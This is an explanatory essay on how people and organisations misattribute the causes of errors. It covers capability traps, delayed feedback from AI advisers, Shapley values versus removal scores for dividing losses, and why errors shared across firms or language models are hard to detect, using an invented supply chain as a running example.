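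One programme aimed to reduce the time parts spent in the factories, which was mostly time waiting between machines. Between 1988 and 1995 it cut average manufacturing time from about fifteen days to less than one, and it freed so much floor space that the division needed two fewer new plants than planned. The other programme, meant to speed up product development, failed to meet most of its objectives. None of the engineers interviewed thought it had made any real difference to their work.

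Most of the engineers thought the new development process was a good idea, but they had no time for it. They had to learn new software, document their designs for reuse and fill in project plans on top of their normal work, and missing a launch date was the one failure managers would not forgive. Senior managers thought the engineers lacked discipline. The manager in charge of the programme suggested that Westerners were culturally less rigorous than the Japanese and Germans.

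According to Repenning and Sterman, managers readily blame workers because people tend to look for a cause that comes just before its effect, rises and falls with it, and lies close to it. A worker's effort meets all three conditions, but a badly maintained machine or an unrealistic schedule may do its damage months later and in another department. Managers also rarely expect to do the worker's job themselves, which makes it harder for them to see the circumstances behind a poor result.

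A manager who blames the process will invest in it, while one who blames the workers will press them to do more. The second manager is likely to see results quickly, even if he is wrong. Suppose a worker spends 36 hours a week making parts and 4 hours maintaining her machine. She makes 10 good parts an hour, or 360 a week. Her manager thinks she is slacking and demands more, so she drops the maintenance, spends all 40 hours making parts and produces 400. The manager doesn't notice the missing maintenance. He sees output rise 11% right after he intervened and concludes that she needed a push.

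If the neglected machine spoils another 2% of her parts each month, she will be back to 360 good parts a week after five months and down to 352 after six. The manager is unlikely to connect this decline with something he did half a year ago. He will probably think she has started slacking again and push her harder, but she has no maintenance time left to give up.

Repenning and Sterman call the decline a capability trap, because people who meet today's target by neglecting maintenance and learning make the process worse and the next target harder to reach. They call the manager's mistake a self-confirming attribution error, because his own intervention produces the evidence for his false belief. Workers may strengthen that belief by hiding the shortcuts they take. In one case, a manager whose team had fallen behind had to phone his boss every hour until a prototype met its specifications.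 The team soon solved the problem, which seemed to justify the demand, but its members had already been working around the clock and the calls took time away from the work.

Improvement programmes look worse than they are for the same reason. Training and repairs take people and machines off production, so output falls at once, while the benefits come later and are harder to see. A manager who ends the programme after a few months will see output recover and may conclude that it never worked. When a firm cuts improvement work gradually, output also takes time to fall. As long as workers still fix problems faster than new ones arise, the process keeps improving, and each cut seems harmless.

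Delay may also help explain why the factory programme succeeded and the development programme did not. Repenning and Sterman cite research showing that halving defects can take less than a year in a simple process, such as running one machine tool, but may take several years in product development. Factory staff could see improvement in their own figures, whereas people judged the development programme mostly by personal experience, anecdote and rumour.

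The study covers two programmes in one division, and most of the evidence comes from interviews after both had ended. Interviewees reviewed the written histories and corrected errors, and there were detailed production figures for the factories. But the explanation was developed from these cases, so they are not an independent test of it. Some workers do slack, so output may rise after a manager applies pressure because he was right about them, or because they are cutting maintenance to satisfy him. To tell the difference, he would need to track maintenance hours and see whether the gain lasted.

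### Correcting the wrong part of a plan

The same problem arises when people make decisions with AI advice. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) had people play a naval battle game with two AI advisers. The analysis covers 26 of the 30 participants. It leaves out three who played a version in which all six games were identical and one who did not use the interface correctly.

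Each player commanded five aircraft for up to seven minutes. Once a minute, they decided how many to send to protect their own aircraft carrier and how many to attack the enemy's. One adviser, DefenseAI, recommended a number for defence, and another, OffenseAI, recommended one for attack. Each adviser based its recommendations only on its own region of the map, and players could ignore either of them. After two practice games, everyone played six games that counted.

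Neither adviser was reliable. DefenseAI's strategy was to send several aircraft together as soon as the enemy arrived, but players tended to score better when they sent defenders later and gradually. OffenseAI favoured attacking early, and the timing of attacks made less difference to the score. A player who wanted to improve after a bad game should therefore have looked at defence first.

After bad games, many players who had attacked early switched to attacking late, even when they kept the same overall defensive strategy. After good games, they were much more likely to keep attacking early. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). Parakh and Feigh suggest that players blamed their losses on too little defence and held back attacking aircraft as a reserve, without rethinking how they defended. If so, the players were roughly right about the cause but changed the part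 of their plan that mattered less.

The experiment cannot show that delay caused this, because every player faced the same delay. Parakh and Feigh varied whether the advisers showed a confidence score, the order of easier and harder games, and how well the advisers had been trained. To test the effect of delay, they would have needed another group that learned the consequences of each decision sooner. The delay was also short, and it was incomplete because the screen showed both sides' scores throughout the game.

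Caution could explain much of the same behaviour. Players adopted more defensive strategies after heavy losses, but showed no clear shift after mild ones. Someone who has just lost badly may hold aircraft back without any theory about what went wrong. Parakh and Feigh inferred players' reasoning from their moves, because they did not analyse players' answers when asked after each game whether either adviser had given bad advice. They also judged the best strategy by what had scored well in these games. The study had only 26 players, and each player's successive games are not independent, so it is better treated as a clear example of a misdirected correction than as a measure of how often people make one.

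### Learning to recognise useful steps

Some people do learn over long chains of decisions. Fang (2012), in *Organizational Learning as Credit Assignment*, offers an explanation for learning curves, such as the falling labour cost of airframes. In her model, organisations gradually learn to recognise the intermediate stages towards a goal and discover what to do at each one, so they reach the goal in fewer steps. She shows through simulation and experiments with people that the model accounts for known patterns in learning curves, including why some organisations learn faster than others and how they adapt to new conditions.

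This kind of learning requires a task that people complete successfully often enough for credit to reach the early steps. If a bank's merger process had ten steps and credit moved back one step with each success, a bank that completed two successful mergers a year would need five years before the first step earned any credit. The intermediate positions also have to keep leading to the same outcomes. If suppliers, staff or software change every year, a position that used to lead to success may no longer do so, and the organisation's rating of it will be out of date.

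Learners must also be able to recognise an intermediate position when they reach it. The sales team can tell that it has finished a bid, but a product developer will find it harder to tell that a half-finished design is on the right track, and a manager may confuse being close to a result with being close to a deadline.

Outside advice can supply some of this knowledge, but *Learning in Temporally Complex Problems*, a later simulation study, found that a little advice can be worse than none. As in the model by Denrell and colleagues, learners had to find a goal through a long sequence of actions, and some received clues about the right action at certain points. Many clues generally helped, but a few could hurt because learners came to overvalue actions that led to a clue, even when those actions took them away from a shorter route.

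One remedy the study suggests is to withhold the advice until learners have some experience of their own. The result comes from simulated learners, and people may be better at noticing that a clue has misled them. But AI advice is often limited in this way. A model may give a good answer about one stage of a process and no help with the rest, and people may then organise their work around that stage.

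In the invented supply chain, the planners need to choose carefully which intermediate results they use to rate orders. The model's delivery forecast is a day short, so the retailer's planner expects to have 200 units left when the goods arrive but will have only 100. If she rates each order by that expected buffer, she credits it with a safe position that does not exist. In the learning rule, the error would be in Q(s′,a′), the estimate of prospects from the new position, and she would pass it back to every decision that led there. Repeating the process would only make her more confident in the wrong rating.

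She would do better to compare the forecast with the date the goods arrive. One late delivery proves little, but she gets a result within about ten days of each order, well before lost sales appear in the accounts. The result also does not depend on the model whose advice she is judging.

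## Why interacting decisions cannot be scored one by one

The retailer's planner can check a forecast against the date the goods arrive, but she has a harder time judging an order because its result also depends on what everyone else ordered. When several people or firms learn from the same results, each changes the evidence the others are learning from.

### Three people correcting one error

Suppose deliveries take ten days and the model forecasts nine. The retailer's buyer notices that stock runs out a day early, so she adds a day to the forecast. The warehouse manager notices too and also adds a day, without telling her. They now plan for eleven days and end up with too much stock. Each decides the extra day was a mistake and removes it, which takes the plan back to nine days. If they look only at stock levels, it will seem to both of them that delivery times keep changing.

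The swings grow if the head of operations joins in. The table shows how many days the retailer plans for at each of four deliveries.

| Who corrects the plan after each delivery | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer alone, by the full error | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Buyer and warehouse manager, each by the full error | 9 | 11 | 9 | 11 |
| All three, each by the full error | 9 | 12 | 6 | 18 |
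| All three, each by a third of the error | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

All three people are responding sensibly to a real error, and any of them could have fixed it alone.

*Adaptive Coordination of a Learning Team* (Lounamaa and March, 1987) models a team in which two members with similar roles revise their beliefs about each other as they gain experience, while a coordinator adjusts how they work together. In the model, learning is a powerful way to improve the team's performance, but the three learners often confound one another. Members' biases about who caused a result, and mistakes in reading the results, make this worse.

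Lounamaa and March suggest that a team can often learn better by learning more slowly, changing fewer things at once and making each change smaller. Two rows of the table show how this can work. The buyer acting alone makes one change at a time, and the three people who each correct a third of the error make smaller changes. But a third is the right share only for three people. If six people each corrected a third of the error, the plan would swing between nine and eleven days again. The safe size of a correction depends on how many others are correcting the same error, and people in different departments may not know that number.

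Firms in a supply chain know even less about one another. Levitt and March observed that one organisation's action is another's outcome, as when the retailer's order becomes the distributor's sales figure. If the retailer orders 100 extra units to be safe, the distributor sees a jump in sales and may prepare for a rise in demand that never comes. Competition can also mislead firms. In models Levitt and March describe, rivals choose between technologies and improve at the ones they use, and the faster learners tend to specialise in the inferior technologies.

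Learning more slowly does not always help when decisions interact. Knudsen and Srikanth (2014), in *Coordinated Exploration*, simulated two specialists designing a product together, such as a materials engineer and an aerodynamics engineer working on a windmill. Each has 64 options, which makes 4,096 combinations with only two valuable peaks. The engineers see only how well the combined design performs. When it performs badly, neither can tell whose choice was wrong, so one may give up a correct belief while the other keeps a false one. Knudsen and Srikanth call this mutual confusion.

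If the engineers share more of what they know, they confuse each other less, but they also settle too early on the few options that both already like. If they learn more slowly, they explore more widely but become harder for each other to predict. The two studies probably reach different results because their problems differ. According to Knudsen and Srikanth, the members of Lounamaa and March's team know all the actions open to them, whereas the engineers have to discover theirs. Slowing down is therefore better advice for people adjusting something familiar, such as an order date, than for people still looking for a workable design.

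### Two ways to divide a loss

Someone who could see every firm's figures might try to calculate how much each order contributed to a loss, using one of two common rules.

The removal score, which computer scientists call a difference reward, compares the actual outcome with the outcome if one decision had been different and the rest had stayed the same. In the supply chain, we "remove" a firm's order by replacing it with the order the firm would have placed if its forecast had been correct.

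The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide what a group achieves among its members. Applied to decisions, the method adds them one at a time and measures how much the loss grows with each. That increase depends on the order in which the decisions are added, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order.

To write the two rules down, let N be the set of all n firms that ran short, and let v(S) be the loss that would occur if only the firms in a group S had run short. Firm i then gets these scores:

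Removal score = v(N) − v(N without i)

Shapley value = the sum, over every group S that leaves out i, of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

|S| is the number of firms in S. The fraction with the factorials is the share of joining orders in which exactly the firms in S come before i. With two firms there are two orders, so the fraction is always one half.

Suppose the distributor and the retailer both follow the model's advice, both run short, and the chain loses 10 thousand pounds. In the first case, the loss happens only if both run short. A customer wants an item that the retailer could sell from its shelf or, if the shelf is empty, get from the distributor by express delivery. If either firm had ordered enough, the chain would have made the sale, so each firm's removal score is 10. The two scores add up to 20, although the chain lost only 10.

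To find the Shapley values, we add the shortages one at a time, in both orders. Whichever comes first does no harm by itself, and the second then causes the whole loss of 10. Each firm's shortage adds 0 in one order and 10 in the other, which averages to a Shapley value of 5.

In the second case, either shortage alone is enough to cause the loss. A builder places one large order, half from the retailer's shelf and half from the distributor's warehouse, and cancels if either half is missing. If we correct only one firm's order, the builder still cancels because the other half is missing. Both removal scores are therefore 0, although the two shortages caused the chain's entire loss of 10. In the Shapley calculation, whichever shortage is added first causes the whole loss and the other adds nothing, so each firm again scores 5.

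| | Loss needs both shortages | Either shortage causes the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Removal score, each firm | 10 | 0 |
| Removal scores added together | 20 | 0 |
| Shapley value, each firm | 5 | 5 |
| Shapley values added together | 10 | 10 |
| Loss avoided by changing the model for both firms | 10 | 10 |

Firms that learn by trial and error run into the same problem without calculating anything. In the second case, a retailer that starts ordering earlier will still lose the builder's business because the distributor is still short, so the retailer will probably conclude that ordering earlier wastes money and stop. In the first case, both firms may start ordering earlier, and each will think it saved the sale. If the retailer later cuts its stock again, it will lose nothing as long as the distributor remains well stocked, and it may decide that delivery forecasts never mattered.

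Shapley values always add up to the total loss, but they don't show how much a firm would save by changing its order. Each firm scores 5 in both cases, yet a firm acting alone can save 10 in the first case and nothing in the second. A manager who spent up to 5 on fixing the retailer's orders would spend too little in the first case and waste the money in the second.

Removal scores can also mislead even when they add up to the total loss. Suppose the retailer, the distributor and the wholesaler are all short, and a loss of 10 occurs whenever the retailer and at least one of the other two are short. The removal score is 10 for the retailer and 0 for each of the others. Someone reading these scores might clear the distributor and the wholesaler, although correcting both of their orders would have prevented the loss. The Shapley values are about 6.7 for the retailer and 1.7 for each of the other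 two.

### How AI teams use these scores

Researchers need such scores in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn to work together and often share a single reward. A program that contributes nothing can then be rewarded for the others' work.

Removal scores take less computation than Shapley values. For a team of 20, we need the actual result and 20 more, each with one member missing. An exact Shapley calculation needs the result for every possible group of members, and there are more than a million such groups. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), which deals with teams of language models, describes Shapley methods as principled but often too computationally demanding to use.

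Researchers therefore approximate the Shapley value. For instance, *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) starts from the Shapley formula for a team of AI agents but in practice scores each worker agent by removing it and leaving the others in place. As the two-firm example shows, this removal score can differ greatly from the Shapley value when team members can substitute for one another or depend on one another.

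*Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two rules. Three AI specialists, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5, discussed patients with rare diseases and agreed on a ranked list of ten diagnoses. The system scored each remark, turned the highest-scoring quarter into written advice and gave it to the specialists in later cases. A better scoring rule should pick out more useful remarks and so lead to better diagnoses.

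To calculate removal scores, the researchers could rerun a round of discussion with one specialist's remark blanked out. For Shapley values, they sampled possible joining orders. They also tried a simpler method, in which an AI judge rated each remark and the specialists shared the credit in proportion to the ratings.

| How the system gave credit | Correct diagnosis ranked first | In the top three | In the top five | In the top ten |
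|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge's ratings | 39% | 51% | 61% | 75% |
| Removal scores | 40% | 53% | 61% | 74% |
| Shapley values | 35% | 49% | 59% | 75% |

Hu and colleagues think the Shapley method did worse because it gave steady credit to remarks that kept the discussion coherent and brought the specialists into agreement, and less credit to the few decisive steps. They generally recommend removal scores, and Shapley values when fairness matters most and there is enough money for the extra computing. The evidence for these recommendations is thin. The written advice came from only 30 cases, so a different 30 might have changed the ranking, and where removal scores beat the judge's ratings, they did so by only one or two points.

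All three specialists in the experiment were GPT-5 with different instructions. If GPT-5 had a false belief about a disease, blanking out one specialist would have left two others that probably shared it. The diagnosis would have stayed wrong, and the removal score would have been close to zero. Shapley values would have spread the credit among the three, but neither method would have shown that the mistake had a single source.

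Even a fair division of credit can encourage bad choices. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *It Pays to Brag?*, consider someone who can produce the same piece of work in several ways. Suppose an engineer can write her own version of a feature, worth 1 to the company, or use a colleague's library that does the whole job, in which case the feature is worth 10. Four conditions of fairness lead uniquely to the Shapley value:

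- the shares add up to the total;
- someone who contributes nothing gets nothing;
- people who contribute equally get equal shares;
- the shares for two results together equal the shares for each added up.

Under this rule, the engineer earns 1 if she writes her own version and 0 if she uses the library, so she has a reason to choose the worse option. Doron-Arad and Mossel prove that the problem remains even when we drop the condition about equal contributors and weaken the last condition.

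They also show that the problem can be avoided by dividing the total equally among everyone who would contribute under at least one of the options. The engineer would then earn 5 with the library and 0.5 without it. This rule gives up the last condition, and it gives the colleague 0.5 even if nobody uses the library. An organisation that wants its staff to make good choices may accept these drawbacks.

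### Treating the shared model as one cause

Both rules measure how much each firm's order contributed. But the distributor and the retailer ran short for the same reason, so we can instead ask what would have happened if the model behind both orders had been right. Both firms would have ordered a day earlier and neither would have run short. The chain would have avoided the loss of 10, whether one shortage was enough to cause it or it took both.

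Changing the model corrects both orders together, so we don't need to know how the shortages interact to get this answer. With four firms, the loss might occur only if at least one, two, three or all four of them are short. In each case, the removal score for a single firm would be either 0 or 10, and changing the model for all four would avoid the whole loss.

Reinforcement learning has a similar shortcut. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Panait and Luke, 2003) describes two robots that have to push a box to a target, with success measured only by how close the box gets. If each robot learns separately, the researcher has to divide the credit for the result between them. If a single learner adjusts both robots' behaviour, the researcher can usually skip this step and give both the same credit.

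A single learner has to consider many more possibilities, though. If each robot can be in 100 states, the pair can be in 10,000. A single learner also needs all the information in one place, which is a burden, as Panait and Luke point out, when the data is naturally spread out. In the supply chain, each firm keeps its own accounts and doesn't have to show them to the others. The model's supplier knows what the model advised but not what each firm lost.

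Looking for a shared cause may also change what investigators examine. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind discuss markets in which large numbers of AI agents trade and delegate work to one another. They note that it is hard to hold anyone accountable when many agents contribute to a result, and they want records that let overseers trace a harmful outcome back through a chain of interactions to its "root decision".

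In the builder's case, no such decision exists, because changing either order alone makes no difference. The same may be true of diffuse causation in general, where many reasonable actions combine to cause harm. Tomašev and colleagues also point out that agents may be copies of one base model, which they expect to reduce conflict within the group. Copies would also tend to share errors, so the root cause in such a market might be the model rather than any decision made with it.

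### When scoring the model goes wrong

This method only works if investigators know which decisions had a common source. Suppose the retailer's shortage came from the model but the distributor's came from a mistyped product code. If the loss needs both shortages, correcting either the model or the code would have prevented it, so each cause scores 10. If either shortage is enough, correcting one cause leaves the other shortage to produce the loss, so each scores 0. Treating the model as one cause removes only the interactions among decisions that share it, so the model and the typing error still interact as the two firms did.

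Investigators can also make the group too small. The distributor and the retailer might buy forecasts from different companies that both rely on the same underlying model. In the builder's case, correcting only the retailer's product would make no difference, so investigators might clear it. Testing the distributor's product separately would have the same result. To find the error, they would have to correct both products at once, which they are unlikely to try unless they already know the two are related.

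Investigators also need a credible replacement to compare the model with, and the choice can reverse the result. If customers want 1,150 units while the firm waits for a delivery, a firm that follows the model reorders at 1,100 and runs 50 units short, while a correct forecast would have left it with enough. But if the firm's planners had assumed eight-day deliveries before it adopted the model, they would have reordered at 1,000 and run 150 units short, so compared with their method the model reduced the shortage by 100 units.

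The model caused a shortage of 50 units compared with a correct forecast, but it prevented a shortage of 100 compared with the planners' old habit. Both comparisons are right. The first measures the harm done by the model's error, and the second, which a supplier defending its product will prefer, is about whether the firm was wise to adopt it.

AI researchers have to make the same choice when they score an agent's actions. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) estimates what would have happened if some of the agent's actions had been replaced by alternatives from a chosen baseline policy, a rule for selecting actions. The credit an action gets therefore depends partly on how good the baseline is. Researchers can run the baseline in a simulation, but the four firms would have to estimate what a different forecast would have led them to do.

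The third condition is the hardest to meet because the calculation assumes that a better model would have left everything else unchanged. Suppose the retailer's buyer has learned to add 100 units to every reorder point (the stock level at which she places a new order). She reorders at 1,200, which is the right level, so the model's error does no harm. If the supplier then corrects the forecast and she keeps her habit, she will reorder at 1,300. The better forecast will look worse in her accounts because she will pay to store 100 units she doesn't need.

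Changing the model for everyone at once also changes the supply chain. After the correction, each firm wants to hold one more day's stock, or 100 units. The retailer orders 100 extra. The distributor has to supply those and add 100 to its own stock, so it orders 200 extra from the wholesaler, which orders 300 extra from the manufacturer. The manufacturer has to make 400 extra units, including 100 for its own stock. That is four days of normal output, and a factory that can run only 10% above its usual rate would need 40 days to catch up.

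During those weeks, deliveries might well take longer than ten days, so the corrected model would understate delivery times, as the old one did. A manager comparing the months before and after the change could conclude that the new model was no better. If the retailer alone had corrected its forecast, the factory would have needed to make only 100 extra units, and the delay would have been much shorter. A trial in a single firm can therefore miss an effect that appears when all the firms in a supply chain change together, which is one reason to randomise whole chains.

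### When the model and its users keep changing

Panait and Luke describe learners that affect one another. When one learner adapts to the others, they adapt in turn, and its new behaviour may no longer suit the situation. Panait and Luke call this moving the goalposts, and warn that it can lead to cycles, chaos, or a stable arrangement that isn't the best one.

The retailer's buyer and the model's supplier can do this to each other without meeting. The buyer adds a day to the forecast because the current version is a day short. When the supplier corrects the model, her extra day becomes the error, and by the time she notices and removes it there may be another version. The supplier can make things worse by training the model on the delivery times customers planned for instead of the actual ones. The model would then learn to forecast ten days, the buyer would plan for eleven, and the next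 version would forecast eleven. The plan would grow by a day with each version until someone questioned the cost of the extra stock.

Frequent updates also leave little evidence about each version of the model. A firm that receives a delivery every ten days sees about nine in a quarter. It needs about 100 deliveries to find the model's error by counting units short, which would take nearly three years. By then, a supplier that updates the model every quarter will have released about ten newer versions.

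Comparing forecasts with arrival dates is much faster. If delivery times typically vary by a day either way, the average over nine deliveries will usually be within about a third of a day of the truth, so the firm can detect a one-day error within a quarter. But it needs to know when the supplier changes the model. If one version's forecasts are a day short and the next version's are a day long, the firm will find no error when it averages them together, even though it ran short in one quarter and was overstocked in the next.

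Hu and colleagues avoided part of this problem by leaving the models unchanged and altering only the written advice that the specialists received. Training AI agents together is unstable because each one's progress changes the conditions in which the others learn. The researchers warn, however, that a growing store of advice may fill up with outdated, repeated or false rules. They plan to give recent advice more weight, remove duplicates and screen out anomalies. Human organisations have much the same problem with routines that outlast the reasons for them.

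The four firms could follow Lounamaa and March's advice and ask the supplier to keep one version of the model in place for, say, six months. That would give them about 18 deliveries, enough to measure the version's error well. Their planners could record their own adjustments separately from the forecast, so that they know what to drop when a new version arrives. But if the supplier already knew about the error, it would have to let the firms run short for half a year while they measured it.

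## Why an error that everyone shares is hard to see

If the supplier keeps one version of the model in place for six months, each of the four firms can measure that version's error against its own arrival dates. But all four follow the same advice during those months. Firms learn a lot by asking why a competitor does better, but this won't reveal an error that the competitor makes too.

### If everyone smoked

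The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described the same difficulty in medicine. In *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985), he asked what researchers would conclude about lung cancer if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day. Medical researchers usually look for causes by comparing people who have a disease with people who don't, or by following a group for years to see who falls ill. If everyone smoked, the main difference between the sick and the healthy would be inherited susceptibility, and the researchers would conclude that lung cancer is a genetic disease.

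Rose adds that in one sense the researchers would be right, because among people who all smoke equally, susceptibility does decide who gets the disease. They would have explained why one smoker falls ill and another doesn't, but not why lung cancer is so common in the population. Rose calls these the causes of cases and the causes of incidence, and argues that they need different kinds of study.

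Rose also gives a real example from Scotland, where there was no visible relation between the softness of a town's water and its death rate from heart disease, because all the water was soft. When researchers included the rest of the United Kingdom, where the water varied much more, they found a correlation of −0.67, with lower death rates in towns with harder water. Towns differ in many other ways, and Rose says only that soft water is "possibly" harmful, but a study confined to Scotland would have given no reason to suspect it.

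A cause can explain little of the variation between individuals even when some people are not exposed to it. *Economic and social determinants of disease*, Marmot's 2001 commentary on Rose's paper, illustrates this with figures from a long-running study of British civil servants. Age, smoking and employment level explained only 7% of the individual variation in lung cancer deaths, because most smokers do not die of lung cancer. Yet 95% of those who died of it were smokers.

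### When every firm has the same adviser

Firms that all rely on one model are in the same position as Rose's smokers. Both are cases of common exposure, in which nearly everyone is subject to the same cause and no unexposed group is left for comparison.

Suppose many firms like the four in the supply chain use the same model, so they all reorder at 1,100 units when they should reorder at 1,200. They differ only in how steady their customers' demand is. The table shows how often each kind of firm runs out of stock before a delivery arrives, assuming demand follows a bell curve.

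| Demand during the ten-day wait | Runs short with a correct forecast | Runs short on the model's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Steady (standard deviation 50) | almost never | 2% of deliveries |
| Ordinary (standard deviation 100) | 2% | 16% |
| Erratic (standard deviation 150) | 9% | 25% |

An investigator who visits these firms can see only the last column. She finds that shortages rise from 2% to 25% as demand becomes more erratic, and reports that erratic demand causes shortages. She is right about why the firms differ. But if there are equal numbers of each kind of firm, a correct forecast would cut the overall shortage rate from about 14% to about 4%, and her data give no sign that the forecast is wrong.

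The data may point to the staff instead. A buyer who routinely adds a day to any forecast will seldom run short, and her managers will probably credit her experience or her good relations with suppliers. They may send other buyers to learn from her. Rose calls traits like these markers of susceptibility. They show who suffers most from a cause, but not what the cause is.

The usual standards of comparison make the error even harder to notice. Rose notes that doctors base "normal" ranges for test results on what is common in the local population, so a problem that most people have looks normal. Firms do much the same when they compare themselves with the industry average. If a typical firm runs short on one delivery in seven, a manager whose firm does the same will see no reason to investigate.

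The consultant may also choose the wrong remedy. Rose contrasts protecting the people at highest risk with reducing everyone's risk, and warns that many people at small risk can produce more cases than a few at high risk. Mothers under 30 have the lowest individual risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome, but they have about half of all such babies because there are so many of them. Likewise, if 900 of the firms have ordinary demand and 100 have erratic demand, the ordinary firms suffer about 85% of the shortages. A consultant who helps only the worst-affected firms would leave most of the losses and have to repeat the work with each new customer of the model.

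Firms are better placed than Rose's smokers in two ways. First, common exposure hides an error from people who compare firms, but not from a planner who checks forecasts against arrival dates. That check works only where the outcome eventually becomes known, and often it doesn't. A lender, for example, rarely learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Second, exposure is seldom complete. Rose points out that researchers could identify smoking as a cause of lung cancer because the people they studied included about as many non-smokers as smokers. Firms that do not use a model, or did not use it last year, can sometimes provide a similar comparison.

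### Why more experience may add almost nothing

Firms that suspect a problem may pool their records, expecting many cases to reveal what a few would hide. Pooling averages out chance errors, but an error that all the firms share stays the same size however many cases they collect.

Suppose a trade association wants to know how long its members' deliveries take, and averages 10,000 of the model's forecasts. These members use less predictable routes than the four firms do, so each forecast misses by about 4.4 days in one direction or the other, for reasons specific to that forecast. The model also makes every forecast one day too short. Averaging largely cancels the separate misses, which shift the result by only about 0.04 days, but it doesn't remove the day missing from every forecast. If deliveries really take ten days on average, the association will get a figure close to nine, and the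 usual margin of error will run from about 8.9 to 9.1, which excludes the true average.

The usual margin of error assumes that the errors are independent. Let m be the number of forecasts, σ (sigma) the typical size of an error, and ρ (rho) the average correlation between the errors in any two forecasts. The variance of the average, which is its standard deviation squared, is then

(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

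With independent errors, ρ is zero and only σ²/m is left. The bracket shows how many times larger the variance becomes when errors go together. Dividing m by it gives the number of independent observations that would be equally informative:

effective number = m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The survey statistician Leslie Kish introduced this correction in a 1965 book because people who live on the same street or in the same town tend to give similar answers.

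In the association's case, ρ is the share of the total variance that comes from the model. If models of this kind are typically off by a day in either direction, ρ is 1²/(1² + 4.4²), or about 0.05, and the 10,000 forecasts carry as much information as 10,000/501, or about 20, independent ones. A margin of error that accounts for the shared error would run from about seven days to eleven, which includes the true value.

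| Number of observations | Effective number if ρ = 0.01 | If ρ = 0.05 | If ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 7 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 50 | 17 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 19.6 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 20.0 | 5.0 |

The effective number of observations never exceeds 1/ρ, however many there are. At a correlation of 0.05, the limit is 20, and collecting 9,000 more forecasts after the first 1,000 raises the effective number by less than 0.5. Splitting the 10,000 forecasts equally between two models with unrelated errors would double the effective number to about 40.

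The formula quantifies a problem Levitt and March warned about, that an organisation pooling experiences that are not independent may hear "an echo of its own previous knowledge". If the wholesaler's planner asks the other three firms whether they also plan for nine days, all three will say yes. She may think four firms reached the same conclusion independently, when all four read the same forecast.

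Two decisions influenced by the same model do not necessarily go wrong together, so the correlation between their errors has to be measured. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that a language model tends to get right or wrong together, perhaps because they all require the same missing knowledge. Ali detected no such groups within a single model when the answers came from independent draws. They appeared when all the questions in one run shared a random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) or the same worked examples in the prompt. Firms that copy one another's prompts may therefore add correlation beyond what the model alone would produce. But Ali's test would not reveal a bias that affects every answer equally, because such a bias changes the overall error rate without creating a pattern among the questions.

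### Do different models make different mistakes?

A firm could avoid its neighbours' errors by using a different model, if the two models err differently. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested more than 350 models to see whether they do. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford University leaderboard.

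Two good models will often agree because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore counted only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and asked how often they chose the same wrong answer. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, models picking among them at random would agree a third of the time, but the average was 60%. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, random guessing would give about 13%, but the average was 42%.

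Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more. On Helm, a shared company was associated with about 2 percentage points more agreement, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 14 points more than an average pair. On the Hugging Face questions the effects were closer, at roughly 7 points for a shared company, 8 for a shared architecture and 5 for higher accuracy. A buyer who switches from one company's leading model to another's may therefore gain little independence.

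Part of this agreement may come from the questions. If one wrong option is especially tempting, models with nothing else in common may all choose it. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this in a study of 38 models on ten sets of questions. They calculated how often two models would give the same wrong answer by chance, given how often each was wrong and how strongly the question's wrong options attracted the other 36 models. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is the maximum, pairs averaged about 0.14, whether their answers were among the closest in meaning or the furthest apart.

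They also measured similarity by how well a compression program could shorten two models' answers when it processed them together. Shared failure was about half as high among the least similar pairs (0.09) as among the most similar (0.17). This suggests that buyers could choose models that fail together less often, although similarity and shared failure were only modestly related overall.

The correction has the same problem Rose described. If all 38 models chose the same wrong answer, the baseline would also rise, and much of their agreement on that question would count as normal. The score is good for finding pairs of models that are unusually alike, but it understates an error common to the whole population.

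Several other researchers have used Kish's formula to work out how many independent opinions a group of models provides. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*, 2026) asked models which of two answers to a prompt was better. Kohli (*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, 2026) asked nine models how two statements are related, for example whether one contradicts the other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models classified software packages.

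| Group of models | Opinions collected | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Five small open models with two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 1.4 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 2.2 |
| Five models classifying software (*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages*) | 5 | 1.6 |

The three leading models in the second row come from three different companies and were right 91–93% of the time. Their errors correlated at 0.56, and all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of a leading model and a small open one hardly correlated (0.07). Adding five small models to six leading ones therefore raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. Yet the three leading models alone still reached a more accurate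 majority verdict, 93.3% against 91.5%, because the small models were much less accurate. Independent errors are valuable, but a firm that accepts less accurate advice to get them may be worse off overall.

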